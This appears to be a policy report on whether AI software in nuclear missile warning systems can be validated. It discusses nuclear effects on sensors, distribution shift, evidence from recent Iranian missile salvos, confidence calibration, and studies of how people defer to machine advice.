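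Nuclear explosions disrupt radar differently, by ionizing air, which then absorbs and bends radio waves. Writing about army radios in *Nuclear Blackout of Tactical Communications*, Berberet (1976) reports that an explosion below about 25 km disturbs a region no more than tens of kilometers across. One above 80 km can ionize regions hundreds of kilometers across, which stay ionized for hours to tens of hours. Higher frequencies are generally less affected. Snyder and colleagues expect local interference at satellite frequencies to last minutes to hours.

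A radar might recover sooner than these figures suggest. According to the Defense Nuclear Agency's *Capabilities of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a fireball often rises out of the signal's path while it can still absorb signals.

Gamma rays that hit the atmosphere also produce an electromagnetic pulse, a surge that can damage electronics on the ground. The first part arrives within a millionth of a second. A later part can last minutes and endanger power grids. The pulse poses little danger to satellites overhead, but it can damage their ground stations.

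| Effect | How it could cause a false alarm | How it could cause a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared glow | A moving patch of hot air resembles a rocket plume | The glow hides a real plume |
| Radiation on a detector | Random bright spots line up like a track | Noise covers a faint plume |
| Ionized air | A radar mistakes an echo from the air for an object, or puts a real object on the wrong path | The radar gets no echo and cannot confirm a launch |
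| Electromagnetic pulse | Damaged equipment sends a corrupted message | A ground station loses power and sends nothing |

A single high-altitude nuclear explosion could also make two sensors fail together, by hiding a missile from an infrared satellite and absorbing the radar signal that should confirm it. Peacetime evidence that the sensors fail independently may therefore not apply.

Laboratory tests can measure how a detector responds to radiation. *Methodology for testing infrared focal-plane arrays in simulated nuclear radiation environments* (Divita, Mills and colleagues, 1992) describes exposing infrared detectors to gamma rays from cobalt-60 and neutrons from reactors. Such tests don't reproduce the scene around a fireball, so engineers have to model it on a computer, and they can check the model only against real explosions from decades ago. None of this public evidence comes from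 today's warning sensors or from learned software.

### Why peacetime scores give no wartime limit

Engineers call a difference between test data and the data a system meets in use a distribution shift. To see what it does to an error rate, let *p*(*x*) be how often a scene *x* occurs in peacetime, *q*(*x*) how often it occurs in war, and *e*(*x*) the chance that the software makes a mistake on it. Then:

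Wartime error rate = Σ *q*(*x*)*e*(*x*) = Σ [*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)] × *p*(*x*)*e*(*x*)

If no scene is more than *W* times as common in war as in peace, the wartime error rate is at most *W* times the peacetime rate. For example, if software misses 0.1% of launches in peacetime and *W* is 50, it would miss at most 5% in war. If *W* is 1,000, the limit is 100%, so a commander learns nothing from it.

A launch seen through a nuclear fireball never occurs in peacetime, so *W* has no finite value and the peacetime score sets no limit on the wartime error rate.

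To get a useful limit on error rates in war or after a nuclear explosion, engineers have to assume how those conditions relate to the ones they tested. For example, they might assume that detection depends only on how bright a plume is compared with the noise. This is reasonable for a simple threshold detector, because engineers wrote the rule it follows. But a neural network may also rely on the texture of the background or the shape of a plume's edge, and a fireball could change both.

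Recent experiments show that learned detectors can have trouble with much smaller changes. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, note that most programs for finding small infrared targets have been tested only on the kind of data they were trained on, and that their performance can fall severely on other kinds. *HyTBE* (2026) reports the same problem and tests a new method on each of three infrared datasets in turn, holding that dataset out of training. The method did better than its competitors, but all three datasets show ordinary scenes.

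The software with the best peacetime score may not be the best in war. *SULAND v2* (2026) compared programs that find landmines in photographs and found that their ranking changed with the location, terrain or lighting. Larger models were not consistently more robust. If the same happens with missile filters, a competition based on archived tracks could select a filter that performs worse in war than one it rejected.

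### War without nuclear explosions

Error rates can change even if the sensors work perfectly, because war changes how many tracks are real. A filter trained on peacetime data, in which real launches are very rare, could mark many wartime missiles as doubtful.

The number of launches can also affect error rates. Hayes notes that hundreds of missiles may be fired in a day in recent wars, far more than crews see in a quiet shift. A large nuclear attack could put hundreds in the air within minutes. If an operator needs 20 seconds to check each track, checking 300 would take 100 minutes, more than three times the flight time of an ICBM. Software that works well on single launches might also merge neighboring plumes or swap their tracks. If three missiles out of 300 were missed, crews would still detect the attack but might not know where some of the warheads were going.

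An enemy might destroy satellites and ground stations or cut the links between them. This is one of the easier wartime conditions to test, because engineers can simulate the losses by deleting data from a recording. With ten sensors and links, each either working or not, there are 1,024 combinations. Replaying 299 recorded launches through all of them would take about eight and a half hours if each replay took a tenth of a second.

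Some less obvious losses would degrade warning data without cutting it off. For theater warning, Strategic Command rates satellite coverage of an area as fully capable only if two satellites can see all of it from different angles, which helps locate a missile in three dimensions. If one satellite fails, the other may still detect a launch but locate it less accurately. Warning messages travel along both a fast path that may not survive an attack and a slower one that should. Computers normally discard the copy that arrives second. If only the slow copy arrived, a model that had always received prompt data might combine an old satellite report with a new radar report.

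Jamming and decoys are harder to test because the enemy designs them, so error rates measured against one design put no upper limit on the rates against another. Jammers transmit radio noise to drown out radar echoes or communications, and decoys imitate a missile, a warhead or a harmless object. A jammer that keeps changing its signal could make a model switch repeatedly between using and discarding a radar's data, and a test with steady noise would not reveal this.

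### What the United States requires

Strategic Command's instruction distinguishes "survivable" from "endurable" parts of the warning system. Survivable parts must keep providing accurate information until an enemy physically destroys them, though the information may arrive late. Endurable parts must last through every phase of a conflict, with "predictable and graceful performance degradation" as conditions worsen. Hayes reports that ballistic missile warning must include endurable parts.

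A learned component would have to meet both halves of that phrase. Suppose testers add increasing disturbance to recorded launches. In this invented example, program A detects 99%, 97%, 90% and then 75% of launches as the disturbance grows, while program B detects 99%, 99%, 98% and then 10%. B is at least as good at the first three levels, so testers who stopped there would choose it, but its collapse at the fourth level is not graceful.

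To show that performance is predictable, developers could predict the results before testers apply kinds of disturbance that are new to the software. If the developers predicted 90% detection and the software achieved 60%, they would not understand it well enough to say how it would perform in war.

### Testing with injected disturbances

Researchers already test other detectors on degraded images. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) lists two benchmarks, Flir-C and LLVIP-C, that add standard image faults to infrared pictures. For missile warning, engineers would need to add modeled fireballs, gamma-ray spikes, missing frames and delayed messages. They should also test these effects together, since one explosion could cause all four.

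Engineers can measure gamma-ray noise in laboratory tests of the actual detector, so this evidence could be fairly strong. The infrared scene a minute after a high-altitude explosion would be much less certain. Testers could vary its brightness, size and duration over a wide range and report the values at which the software begins to fail. A commander would then know which conditions the software could tolerate, even if nobody knew how likely those conditions were.

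### Reporting a loss of capability

A warning system can also alert its crew when it is no longer reliable. SBIRS already calculates in real time the weakest theater missile signal it can detect in each area. Theater crews must immediately report any change in capability they expect to last more than two minutes.

For learned software, *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) proposes a monitor that estimates how a detector would respond at different thresholds under current conditions. The monitor learns from deliberately altered images, but it also has to learn about the particular detector, because two disturbances that look alike to a person can affect a detector differently.

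A monitor could instead report only that conditions have changed, without predicting whether each detection is correct. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tests such a monitor on images with five levels of added degradation, of different kinds from those used in training. In missile warning, it might alert a crew to an abnormal picture without indicating whether a missile was hidden in it.

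Such monitors are also unreliable in some conditions. *TASTE* (2026) finds that success in recognizing unfamiliar images varies substantially with the dataset and the type of disturbance. According to *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), it is often unrealistic to expect one threshold to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones perfectly.

If the monitor wrongly reported a loss of capability in 1% of normal ten-minute periods, it would raise about 526 false alarms a year, and crews would probably start ignoring it. NORAD has treated unexplained outages during crises as signs of attack, so a mistaken report in a crisis could instead make a false warning more credible.

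### Falling back to simpler software

The conventional backup software described earlier could take over when conditions become too abnormal, since engineers can calculate how it responds to noise. The switch need not rely on the AI to detect those conditions. The United States has separate satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions, and their detections could trigger it. Jamming and decoys would need other triggers.

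Strategic Command already has a more drastic fallback for when both main ground stations can no longer process strategic warnings. Crews follow preset rules for releasing reports, classifying missiles and passing information by voice. Those procedures would still need enough trained people and working equipment after an AI system was introduced.

Simpler software has never operated in a nuclear war either, and it may miss faint launches that the AI would have detected. Switching to it during an attack could also lose tracks or assign new numbers to missiles already being tracked, causing a commander to count them twice. Designers could reduce that danger by running both programs continuously and matching their track numbers before any failure. Testers would then need to interrupt the AI during a simulated salvo and check that every missile kept its number.

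## What do conventional missile wars show?

Wars fought with conventional missiles are the closest thing to a live test of missile warning. Since 2024, US crews have tracked Iranian salvos of up to 200 ballistic missiles, and in 2026 they tracked launches while Iran was hitting radars in the region. Governments have published many figures about these attacks, but almost none are error rates for missile warning.

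### Scuds in 1991 and Patriots in 2003

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired about 90 Scuds, a type of short-range ballistic missile, at Israel and the Gulf states. US satellites designed to spot much larger Soviet missiles also detected Scud launches, which gave people a few minutes to take shelter. The deadliest failure came at the interception stage, when a Patriot air defense battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track a Scud that then killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. Over about 100 hours of continuous running, a tiny error in how the battery's computer counted time had grown to a third of a second, so the radar looked in the wrong part of the sky. Testers who ran the software for only a few hours at a time would probably have missed the error.

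During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Messmer points out that this happened even though human operators were in the loop. Coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions while Iraq fired only about two dozen missiles, so even a very small chance of mistaking each aircraft for a missile was enough to cause fatal errors.

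### Iran's salvos of 2020 and 2024

In January 2020, Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at US forces at Al Asad Air Base in Iraq. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* dates the rise in multiple-missile attacks to that strike, but gives no detection rate or warning time for the attack.

The magazine gives much more detail about April 13, 2024, when Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones at Israel. A crew of about half a dozen worked on each track. They checked its trajectory and profile, and a second experienced operator had to agree before they notified an operations center, which worked out who was in danger. The crew on duty had only just formed and was still learning to work together.

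In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Iran to Golden Dome* (2025), Lieutenant General Douglas Schiess says that a decade earlier the warning system was meant to handle "tens" of missiles at a time. He says it gave the needed warning in April, but "There was latency in it. There was mistyping." Officials seldom describe errors under load this frankly, though Schiess did not say how many missiles the crews misclassified.

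By October, the Space Force had responded by letting the software release some reports automatically while people monitored it. Operators of its regional ground stations had previously confirmed and classified each missile before sending a report. Schiess said the Space Force allowed automatic release only in a "specific situation" because it feared that the software might mistakenly report an attack on North America. Error rates measured when people released every report would not apply to reports the software releases automatically.

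Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles in its second attack, on October 1, 2024. An officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’* said crews had better data and "a lot better warning times", but gave no numbers. *Seconds Matter*, a Space Force article (Ayre, 2026), says one team cut processing times by more than 38%. It also credits the team with "a 74 percent reduction across 150 missile defense engagements", but doesn't say what fell by 74%.

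The cause of the improvement is hard to identify because, between the two attacks, the Space Force updated its software, shortened its reports and trained crews on scenarios based on the April attack. It also removed bottlenecks so that its data systems could record far more events. The April records may therefore be incomplete, which matters if they are used to test an AI.

The nearest thing to a public detection rate comes from comparing official counts. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* notes that the Pentagon and Iran both counted about 200 launches in October, while Israel counted about 180. Videos of 45 or 46 of the launches show four failures. The likely explanation is that US satellites detected all 200 launches, but about 20 missiles failed soon afterward, before they rose high enough for Israeli radars to see them. But both counts of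 200 are round numbers, so the Pentagon could still have said "approximately 200" if the satellites had missed ten launches, or 5%.

### Late and missing sirens in Israel

Israel's public alerts provide better evidence about warning time, because anyone can record when they arrive. In June 2025, when Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel in 12 days, the military's Home Front Command tried a three-stage warning. The Jerusalem Post (2025) reports that the first stage came 18 to 30 minutes ahead, when Iranian crews seemed to be preparing to fire. The second came about ten minutes ahead, after a launch, and a siren followed 90 seconds before impact.

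Within days, the first stage had warned people both too early and too late. One warning kept people near shelters for about four hours because Iran did not fire when expected. Another time, Iran fired sooner than expected, and some people did not reach shelter in time. The Home Front Command dropped the first stage and kept the two based on detected launches. Signs of preparation had given more warning time than a rocket plume but were much less reliable.

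In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, the Home Front Command said its procedure was to issue a general warning 10 to 20 minutes before impact and sound a siren about 90 seconds before impact, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). The general warning often came later than that. The Times of Israel's *Home Front Command issues shorter alerts for Iranian missiles this evening* reported gaps of one to three minutes between the first warning and the siren on one March evening, compared with roughly four to eight minutes on earlier days. If the siren sounded 90 seconds before impact, people usually had about five and a half to nine and a half minutes of warning, but only two and a half to four and a half that evening.

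The military blamed "operational factors" in how it detected the launches. Fabian (2026), in *IDF*, thought damage to US radars was highly unlikely to be the cause, because Iran had hit them days earlier and warnings later that night were close to normal.

In some attacks, sirens failed to sound. On June 22, 2025, an Iranian warhead hit a residential area of Haifa and wounded eight people, according to Ynet's *IDF confirms Iranian warhead hit Haifa without siren after system glitch*. The warhead had separated from the missile in flight, and Israel fired its interceptors at the wrong piece. The missile was of a known type. Residents had received the early phone warning, so the system detected the launch but then lost track of the warhead.

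At first, the military suspected that a faulty Israeli interceptor had crashed in Haifa and that no siren had sounded because no missile was heading there (Fabian 2025). For about two days, the public explanation therefore presented a missed detection as a correct decision not to sound a siren. Investigators found the mistake because the warhead exploded in a city, and they might have had no reason to look if it had landed in the sea.

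In March 2026, two missiles from the Lebanese group Hezbollah hit central Israel without sirens or interception. Fabian (2026) reported in *IDF finds ‘isolated failure’ allowed 2 Hezbollah rockets to impact without sirens* that the military called this an "isolated failure". Calculating a failure rate would require the number of attacks, which the word "isolated" does not give.

### False alerts during the lulls

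On June 26, 2026, about a week after the United States and Iran reached an interim ceasefire, phones in Dubai received a missile alert. AP's *Missile alert goes off in Dubai but authorities quickly tell the public* (2026) reports that authorities soon told people to disregard it. The government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) blamed a technical malfunction in its early warning system, according to Gulf Daily News' *UAE says false public warning caused by technical malfunction*.

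Fighting resumed in July. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports sirens in Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar on July 9. The UAE issued an alert that month for an attack that never entered its territory, and another on August 18, when Iran fired two missiles that fell in the sea. *UAE says Iran targeted its territory with two missiles after first alert* (Witherspoon, 2026) lists all three UAE alerts. One of the three was false, or two if the July alert counts as false. With so few alerts, even one false alert in three is compatible with a long-run false share anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

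The timing fits Bayes' theorem. The one alert during the ceasefire was false, and the two after fighting resumed followed real launches.

Israel also had false alerts after the spring fighting with Iran ended. Arab News' *Israeli military says hostile aircraft sirens in north were false alarm* (2026) reports that Israel attributed aircraft sirens in the north on May 26 to a false identification. Dawn's *Israeli army says recent hostile aircraft alert was ‘false identification’* (2026) reports the same explanation for sirens in the south in June. Ynet's *False alarm triggers sirens in Golan Heights in first since November* describes an earlier case on the Golan Heights, in which the Iron Dome defense system fired interceptors at targets that operators had wrongly identified as hostile.

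Israel's false missile warnings had more ordinary causes. JNS's *Technical glitch triggers false missile warning in central Israel* describes a malfunction that sent warnings to phones, and Israel National News reports that an old alert reached some areas late. Better software for recognizing missiles would not have prevented either false warning, nor the one caused by a failed chip at NORAD in 1980.

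The number of sirens is a poor measure of false alarms. Israel recorded more than 13,000 on the first day of the 2026 war, according to Ynet's *Want to take a shower?*, but each of about 1,700 zones has its own alert, so the average was fewer than eight per zone. Israel also warns people where debris from an interception may fall, so a siren with no impact can be correct. Ukrainian authorities have often sounded nationwide alerts when a Russian MiG-31K takes off, because the aircraft can carry a fast ballistic missile. If it lands without firing, people have sheltered unnecessarily, but not because of a sensor error.

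### Whether AI helped

Reports conflict on whether Israel's missile alert system uses AI. In The Media Line's *Missile Barrage, Endless Sirens*, an Israeli military official said during the 2026 war that AI was "not something that we use right now" in the system. *In Israel, an Alert System Upgraded with Every New War* (2026), an AFP report carried by This Is Beirut, credits AI with making alerts more local, so that a missile aimed at southern Tel Aviv no longer sets off sirens across the city.

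The official and the specialists AFP quotes could both be right. The Israeli Air Force detects missiles and predicts where they will land, and the Home Front Command then sends the alerts. The official was describing how alerts are sent, while the specialists were talking mostly about analyzing launches and combining sensor data. But AFP doesn't identify the software that predicts impact points or compare its errors with those of an older program. Smaller alert zones and better radar tracking could also explain much of the improvement.

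On the American side, Buckley had been using the FORGE data-processing software for five months when the war began, so the software probably processed data from some of the Iranian launches. Its contractor says it contains machine learning. In an April 2026 speech, General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said that US systems detected launches and passed on the information "in real time" (Combs 2026, *No one can hear you screen*), but he gave no error rates.

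### How wartime volume compares with a quiet shift

Hayes takes the figure of six to 20 missiles in a quiet Buckley shift from a November 2025 video. Russia was bombarding Ukraine at the time, so this is not really a peacetime figure. The older average is about 300 missile events a year, or less than one a day.

In the first four days of the 2026 war, Iran launched more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. That is about 125 ballistic missiles a day, or roughly 60 in a 12-hour shift, three to ten times as many as in a quiet shift. Salvos are more demanding than this average suggests because most of the missiles arrive close together. In April 2024, for example, crews faced about 150 ballistic and cruise missiles within hours.

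Some of the largest totals include weapons that infrared satellites may not detect well. CSIS says that Russian launches have routinely reached 700 a day, but this counts drones as well as missiles. Small drones have no large rocket plume, and Hayes doubts that the US warning system can reliably track them or cruise missiles. Buckley's software may therefore have handled fewer than 700 tracks on a day with 700 launches.

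### What governments choose to publish

Most official figures are for interceptions, so they measure air defense rather than warning. A warning system can detect a missile that the interceptors then miss, or fail to detect one that lands harmlessly. The figures are hard to compare even as measures of defense.

| Source | Attack | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Hagari, in *Operational Update by IDF Spokesperson, Rear Admiral Daniel Hagari* | April 2024 | Over 300 missiles and drones, 99% intercepted |
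| JNS's *Despite cluster challenge, Israel maintains high interception rate against Iranian missiles* (2026) | 2026, partway through | More than 400 missiles, 92% intercepted |
| Israel Hayom's *Iran's next war could hit Israel faster than ever* (2026) | 2026, 40 days | 550 missiles, 25 sites of significant destruction |
| Al-Quds' *Hebrew Report Reveals Air Defense Systems Failed to Intercept a Quarter* (2026) | 2026, 40 days | Nearly 650 missiles, 77 of which got through |

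The first three rows give Israeli military figures, and the last gives leaked Israeli data reported second-hand. The two totals for the 40-day war differ by about 100 missiles, or about 15% of the larger total. One may include launches that failed early or fell short. Nobody could use such totals to tell whether a warning system had missed 1% of launches or 5%.

Gulf states also differed in what they counted. According to CSIS, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia reported only the missiles and drones they intercepted. The UAE reported both detections and interceptions until March 9, then only detections.

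Governments have good reasons to publicize successes and keep failures secret. Israel admitted the misses in Haifa and central Israel after residents had seen the damage. Some bad news about US systems has also become public. *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to ‘evolve’* (Novelly, 2026) reports Whiting's statement in August that Iran had hit key radars. A study described in *Why Israelis are still running for shelter after most of Iran’s missiles* (Jewish Insider, 2026) found that attacks on radars and communication links had weakened air defenses. Neither article gives the number of launches that went undetected as a result.

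### What the data can validate

Officials with access to the secret records could learn much more than the public can, but only about some of the errors that matter in nuclear warning.

| What they need to know | What these wars offer |
|---|---|
| Detection of common missile types | Hundreds of real launches, with impacts and wreckage to check against |
| Processing under load | Salvos of up to 200 missiles |
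| Crew performance | Real pressure, mostly in attacks that crews expected |
| False alarms in calm periods | Very little |
| Launches from submarines | Nothing from Iran's attacks |
| Effects of nuclear explosions on sensors | Nothing |

If satellites detected all 550 missiles fired at Israel in 2026, the usual formula would give an upper limit of about 0.5% for the missed-detection rate. But missiles in one salvo may not count as separate trials. If Iran fired them in groups of 20, and the software detected either all or none of each group, the 550 missiles would count as only about 27 trials, and the upper limit would be about 10%. The right limit is somewhere between the two.

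The war records are most valuable for testing software under load, because engineers can replay a real salvo through a new program and compare its results with the old program's. In a September 2026 request for an AI tool, quoted by Peck, the Pentagon wrote that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects".

These wars tested crews under favorable conditions, because the crews had reason to expect the attacks. Before Iran's April 2024 attack, it had promised to retaliate, and operators knew that something was coming. Buckley's crews also had advance warning of Iran's June 2025 attack on Al Udeid, a US base in Qatar. BBC's *'Sparring in space'* notes that such warning is unusual. Schiess and another general said they had learned to add staff when intelligence pointed to an attack, so crews were sometimes reinforced as well as alert. A surprise nuclear attack might come in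 the tenth hour of a dull shift, when the crew is less alert and has no extra staff.

The biggest gap in the evidence from these wars is the false alarm rate. Forty days of war without a false alarm would show only that the wartime rate was below about 27 a year, and would not establish the rate in calm periods. Theater crews also work to the looser standard of assured warning, so their false alarm rate would not apply to strategic warning even if it were public.

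The share of alarms that are real in a conventional missile war would not carry over to warning of a much rarer attack. Suppose a theater system decides every ten minutes whether an attack is under way, detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of the periods without one. With 20 attacks a day, about 94% of its alarms would be real, and crews would have good reason to trust it. If attacks came once a century, the same system would give about 526 false alarms a year, and only about one alarm in 53,000 would be real. An AI trained on the wartime records might report 94% confidence in both cases, unless engineers corrected it for how rare attacks are in peacetime.

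## Can warning crews use an AI system's stated confidence?

Warning officers already state their confidence, but in words. In Marsh's account, NORAD's commander takes about 30 seconds to decide whether to report high or low confidence in an attack. Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, gives a timeline of a launch on warning. About four minutes after launch, teams at NORAD and Strategic Command must report no, medium or high confidence. Medium or high confidence is enough for officers to contact the president.

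In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, requested an AI tool that would give its own alerts confidence scores. The tool could also feed them into automated workflows, so a score could trigger an action before anyone had judged it. Contractors should show that their tools are faster and more accurate than existing systems, but Peck mentions no requirement to show that the scores are right. A tool could be more accurate than existing systems and still assign 90% confidence to alerts that are real only 60% of the time.

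### Measuring calibration

Confidence scores are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the alerts scored at 90% turn out to be real. To check this, testers group past alerts by score and count how many in each group were real. In this invented example, software has estimated the chance that each of 1,000 alerts is a missile launch.

| Stated probability | Alerts | Real launches | Observed frequency |
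|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| 30% | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 70% | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| 90% | 200 | 150 | 75% |

The software is overconfident at both ends of the confidence scale. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency, is 10 percentage points.

Software can have a low calibration error and still be useless. Half of the alerts were real, so a program that gave every alert 50% would have a calibration error of zero without helping the crew tell real alerts from false ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of AI models that act as judges, avoids this problem by relying mainly on other measures, including the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a launch as 1 and anything else as 0. Lower scores are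 better. The software in the table scores 0.234, and the program that always gives 50% scores 0.25.

Testers could build a table of how often each confidence score proves correct for launches in general, because satellites record hundreds a year. They cannot build one for nuclear attacks. Checking a score of 90% to within about six percentage points would take about 100 alarms with that score, and about 90 of them would have to be real attacks if the score were accurate.

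Peacetime records can reveal only scores that are too high. If the software gave each of two unrelated alarms a 90% chance of being an attack and both proved false, correct scores would produce that result only 1% of the time. Peacetime records include no real attacks, so they cannot show whether the software would give one a score of just 0.1%.

Crews also need to know what the percentage refers to. For the Soviet training launch of March 1980, a system would have been right to report nearly 100% confidence that a missile had been launched, but the launch was not an attack. If a screen showed only "98%", an officer could mistake confidence in a launch for confidence in an attack.

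### The base rate inside a score

An AI system's stated confidence depends on how common attacks were in its training data. Developers may train the software on a much higher proportion of attacks than it will encounter in use, because a realistic mix would contain almost none. Suppose half of the training cases are simulated attacks, and the software gives an event a 90% chance of being an attack. Those are odds of 9 to 1, and the odds in the training data were 1 to 1, so the sensor data have a likelihood ratio of 9. If the chance of attack before the alarm was really one in 10,000, the corrected odds are 9 × 1/9,999, a probability of about 0.09%.

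For any mix of training data, the correction is:

Corrected odds = [score / (1 − score)] × [real odds before the alarm / odds in the training data]

| Score from data that were half attacks | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack if it was 1 in 10,000 before | Chance of attack if it was 1 in 100 before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 0.09% | 8% |
| 99% | 99 | 1% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 9% | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 50% | 99% |
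| 99.999% | 99,999 | 91% | 99.9% |

A screen that rounded to whole percentages would show the last three scores as 100%, although the corrected figures in the third column range from 9% to 91%.

The correction assumes that only the share of attacks has changed, and that attacks and harmless events each look as they did in training. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) treats a changed loan default rate as only one possible reason for wrong probabilities and tests whether the data fit that explanation. Lenders can run that test because they eventually learn who defaulted, but nobody has a comparable record of nuclear attacks.

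The original score also has to be accurate. If only 75% of events scored at 90% were attacks, even in the training mix, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the corrected chance falls to 0.03%. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) gives this as a reason that correcting for the base rate alone is not enough.

### Reporting the likelihood ratio

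If the software reported only the likelihood ratio, the commander would supply the starting probability instead of using one that a developer set when assembling the training data.

Crews might, however, mistake a likelihood ratio of 1,000 for odds of 1,000 to 1 that an attack is under way. If the chance of an attack was one in 10,000 beforehand, that ratio raises it to about 9%. A display could show the result for several starting probabilities, as the table does, but it would take a few seconds longer to read.

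Large likelihood ratios are also hard to establish. Raising the probability of an attack from one in 10,000 to 90% takes a ratio of about 90,000. Even if every attack produced a score high enough to justify that increase, no more than one harmless event in 90,000 could do so. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 270,000 independent harmless events, none with a score that high. That is about three and a half years of the Space Force's tracks, and the assumption that every attack scores that high would still come from simulation.

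### Recalibration

Engineers can often repair an overconfident score with temperature scaling. If *z* is the software's raw output for a track, the adjusted probability is:

P(launch) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*))

They choose the temperature, *T*, using labeled cases that the software did not train on. A temperature of 2 would turn 90% into 75% and 70% into 60%, which would correct the overconfidence of the software in the first table. The adjustment leaves the tracks in the same order of confidence, so it improves the percentages without making the software better at telling missiles from fires.

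Temperature scaling is not guaranteed to work in conditions unlike those in the labeled cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested it on models that classify satellite images, choosing the temperature on clear images and then adding cloud. At one level of cloud, one model's average calibration error was 40.0 percentage points before the adjustment and 40.3 after. Neither of the other two methods tested fully solved the problem, though one roughly halved the overconfidence in heavy cloud.

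Under new conditions, a model's calibration can get worse even where its accuracy partly survives, according to earlier work cited in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026). A test showing that a missile filter still detected most launches under jamming would therefore not show that its confidence scores were still well calibrated. The paper also notes that larger models and larger training sets have tended to help with both accuracy and calibration.

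Developers have many other methods to try. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) examines five ways of training for calibration, combined with ten corrections applied after training. Engineers can also give more weight to past cases that resemble the new conditions. But *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* notes that this works only if the old data include such conditions and the same evidence still points to the same answer. The first requirement rules out launches seen through a nuclear fireball.

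### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the percentage with a list of possible labels. Engineers run the software on labeled cases and record the probability it gave each correct label. For 99% coverage, they set a cutoff that about 99% of these probabilities meet or exceed. For a new track, the software lists every label whose probability meets the cutoff. If the list contains both "missile" and "harmless", the software cannot rule out either one.

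If the new tracks come from the same mix of conditions as the labeled ones, the list will contain the correct label at least 99% of the time on average, no matter how poor the software is. Poor software will produce more lists that contain both labels.

Like an overall accuracy figure, that average can be high even if the software misses every launch, because real launches are so rare that a list that always read "harmless" would easily reach 99%. Engineers can set a separate limit for missiles, but this requires at least 99 recorded launches for 99% coverage and 999 for 99.9%. This separate guarantee still holds if missiles become more or less common, but not if the way they look to the sensors changes. There are no recorded cases of nuclear attacks, so the software could meet the guarantee for them only by listing "attack" as a possibility every time.

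### How people respond to machine advice

Even a calibrated confidence score helps only if crews give it the right weight. People may rely on a machine more than its record justifies, which researchers call automation bias, or reject its advice when it is right, which they call algorithm aversion.

An undergraduate thesis tested automation bias in a nuclear setting. Its 113 participants read about five simulated crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators, and had under two minutes per crisis to decide whether to strike first. Some saw a risk estimate that they believed came from an AI. In the last crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI gave a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a strike. Of the participants whose AI had performed well in the four earlier crises, 31.4% chose to strike, compared with 9.1% of those who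 had seen the AI make one glaring mistake and 8.8% of those without an AI.

The groups were small (the percentages correspond to about 11, three and four people), and 68% of participants reported no significant relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human, so participants might have deferred to any adviser. The AI also recommended a strike, so the experiment cannot show how much the 67% mattered by itself.

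Experiments with military participants have found less deference. They build on *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), in which Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. Participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. With AI advice, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a moderate amount and 16% for those who knew most.

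Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants of similar age and education. In rounds where people could check the answer from the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, though some may have trusted their first answer. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), although the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. Warning crews could likewise trust a confidence score because someone had told them the software was thoroughly tested.

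*Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution (2026), used a replica of an AI targeting system. Its abstract, in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), gives a sample of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if collateral damage would be high. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky found no automation bias but urges caution about a single study. Greater willingness to approve a strike is also not evidence of better judgment.

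In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian trainee officers watch video clips and decide whether to shoot a person approaching friendly troops. There was no statistically significant difference in their decisions between correct labels, wrong labels and no labels. But the trainees knew that the labels could be wrong, and they could see the person for themselves.

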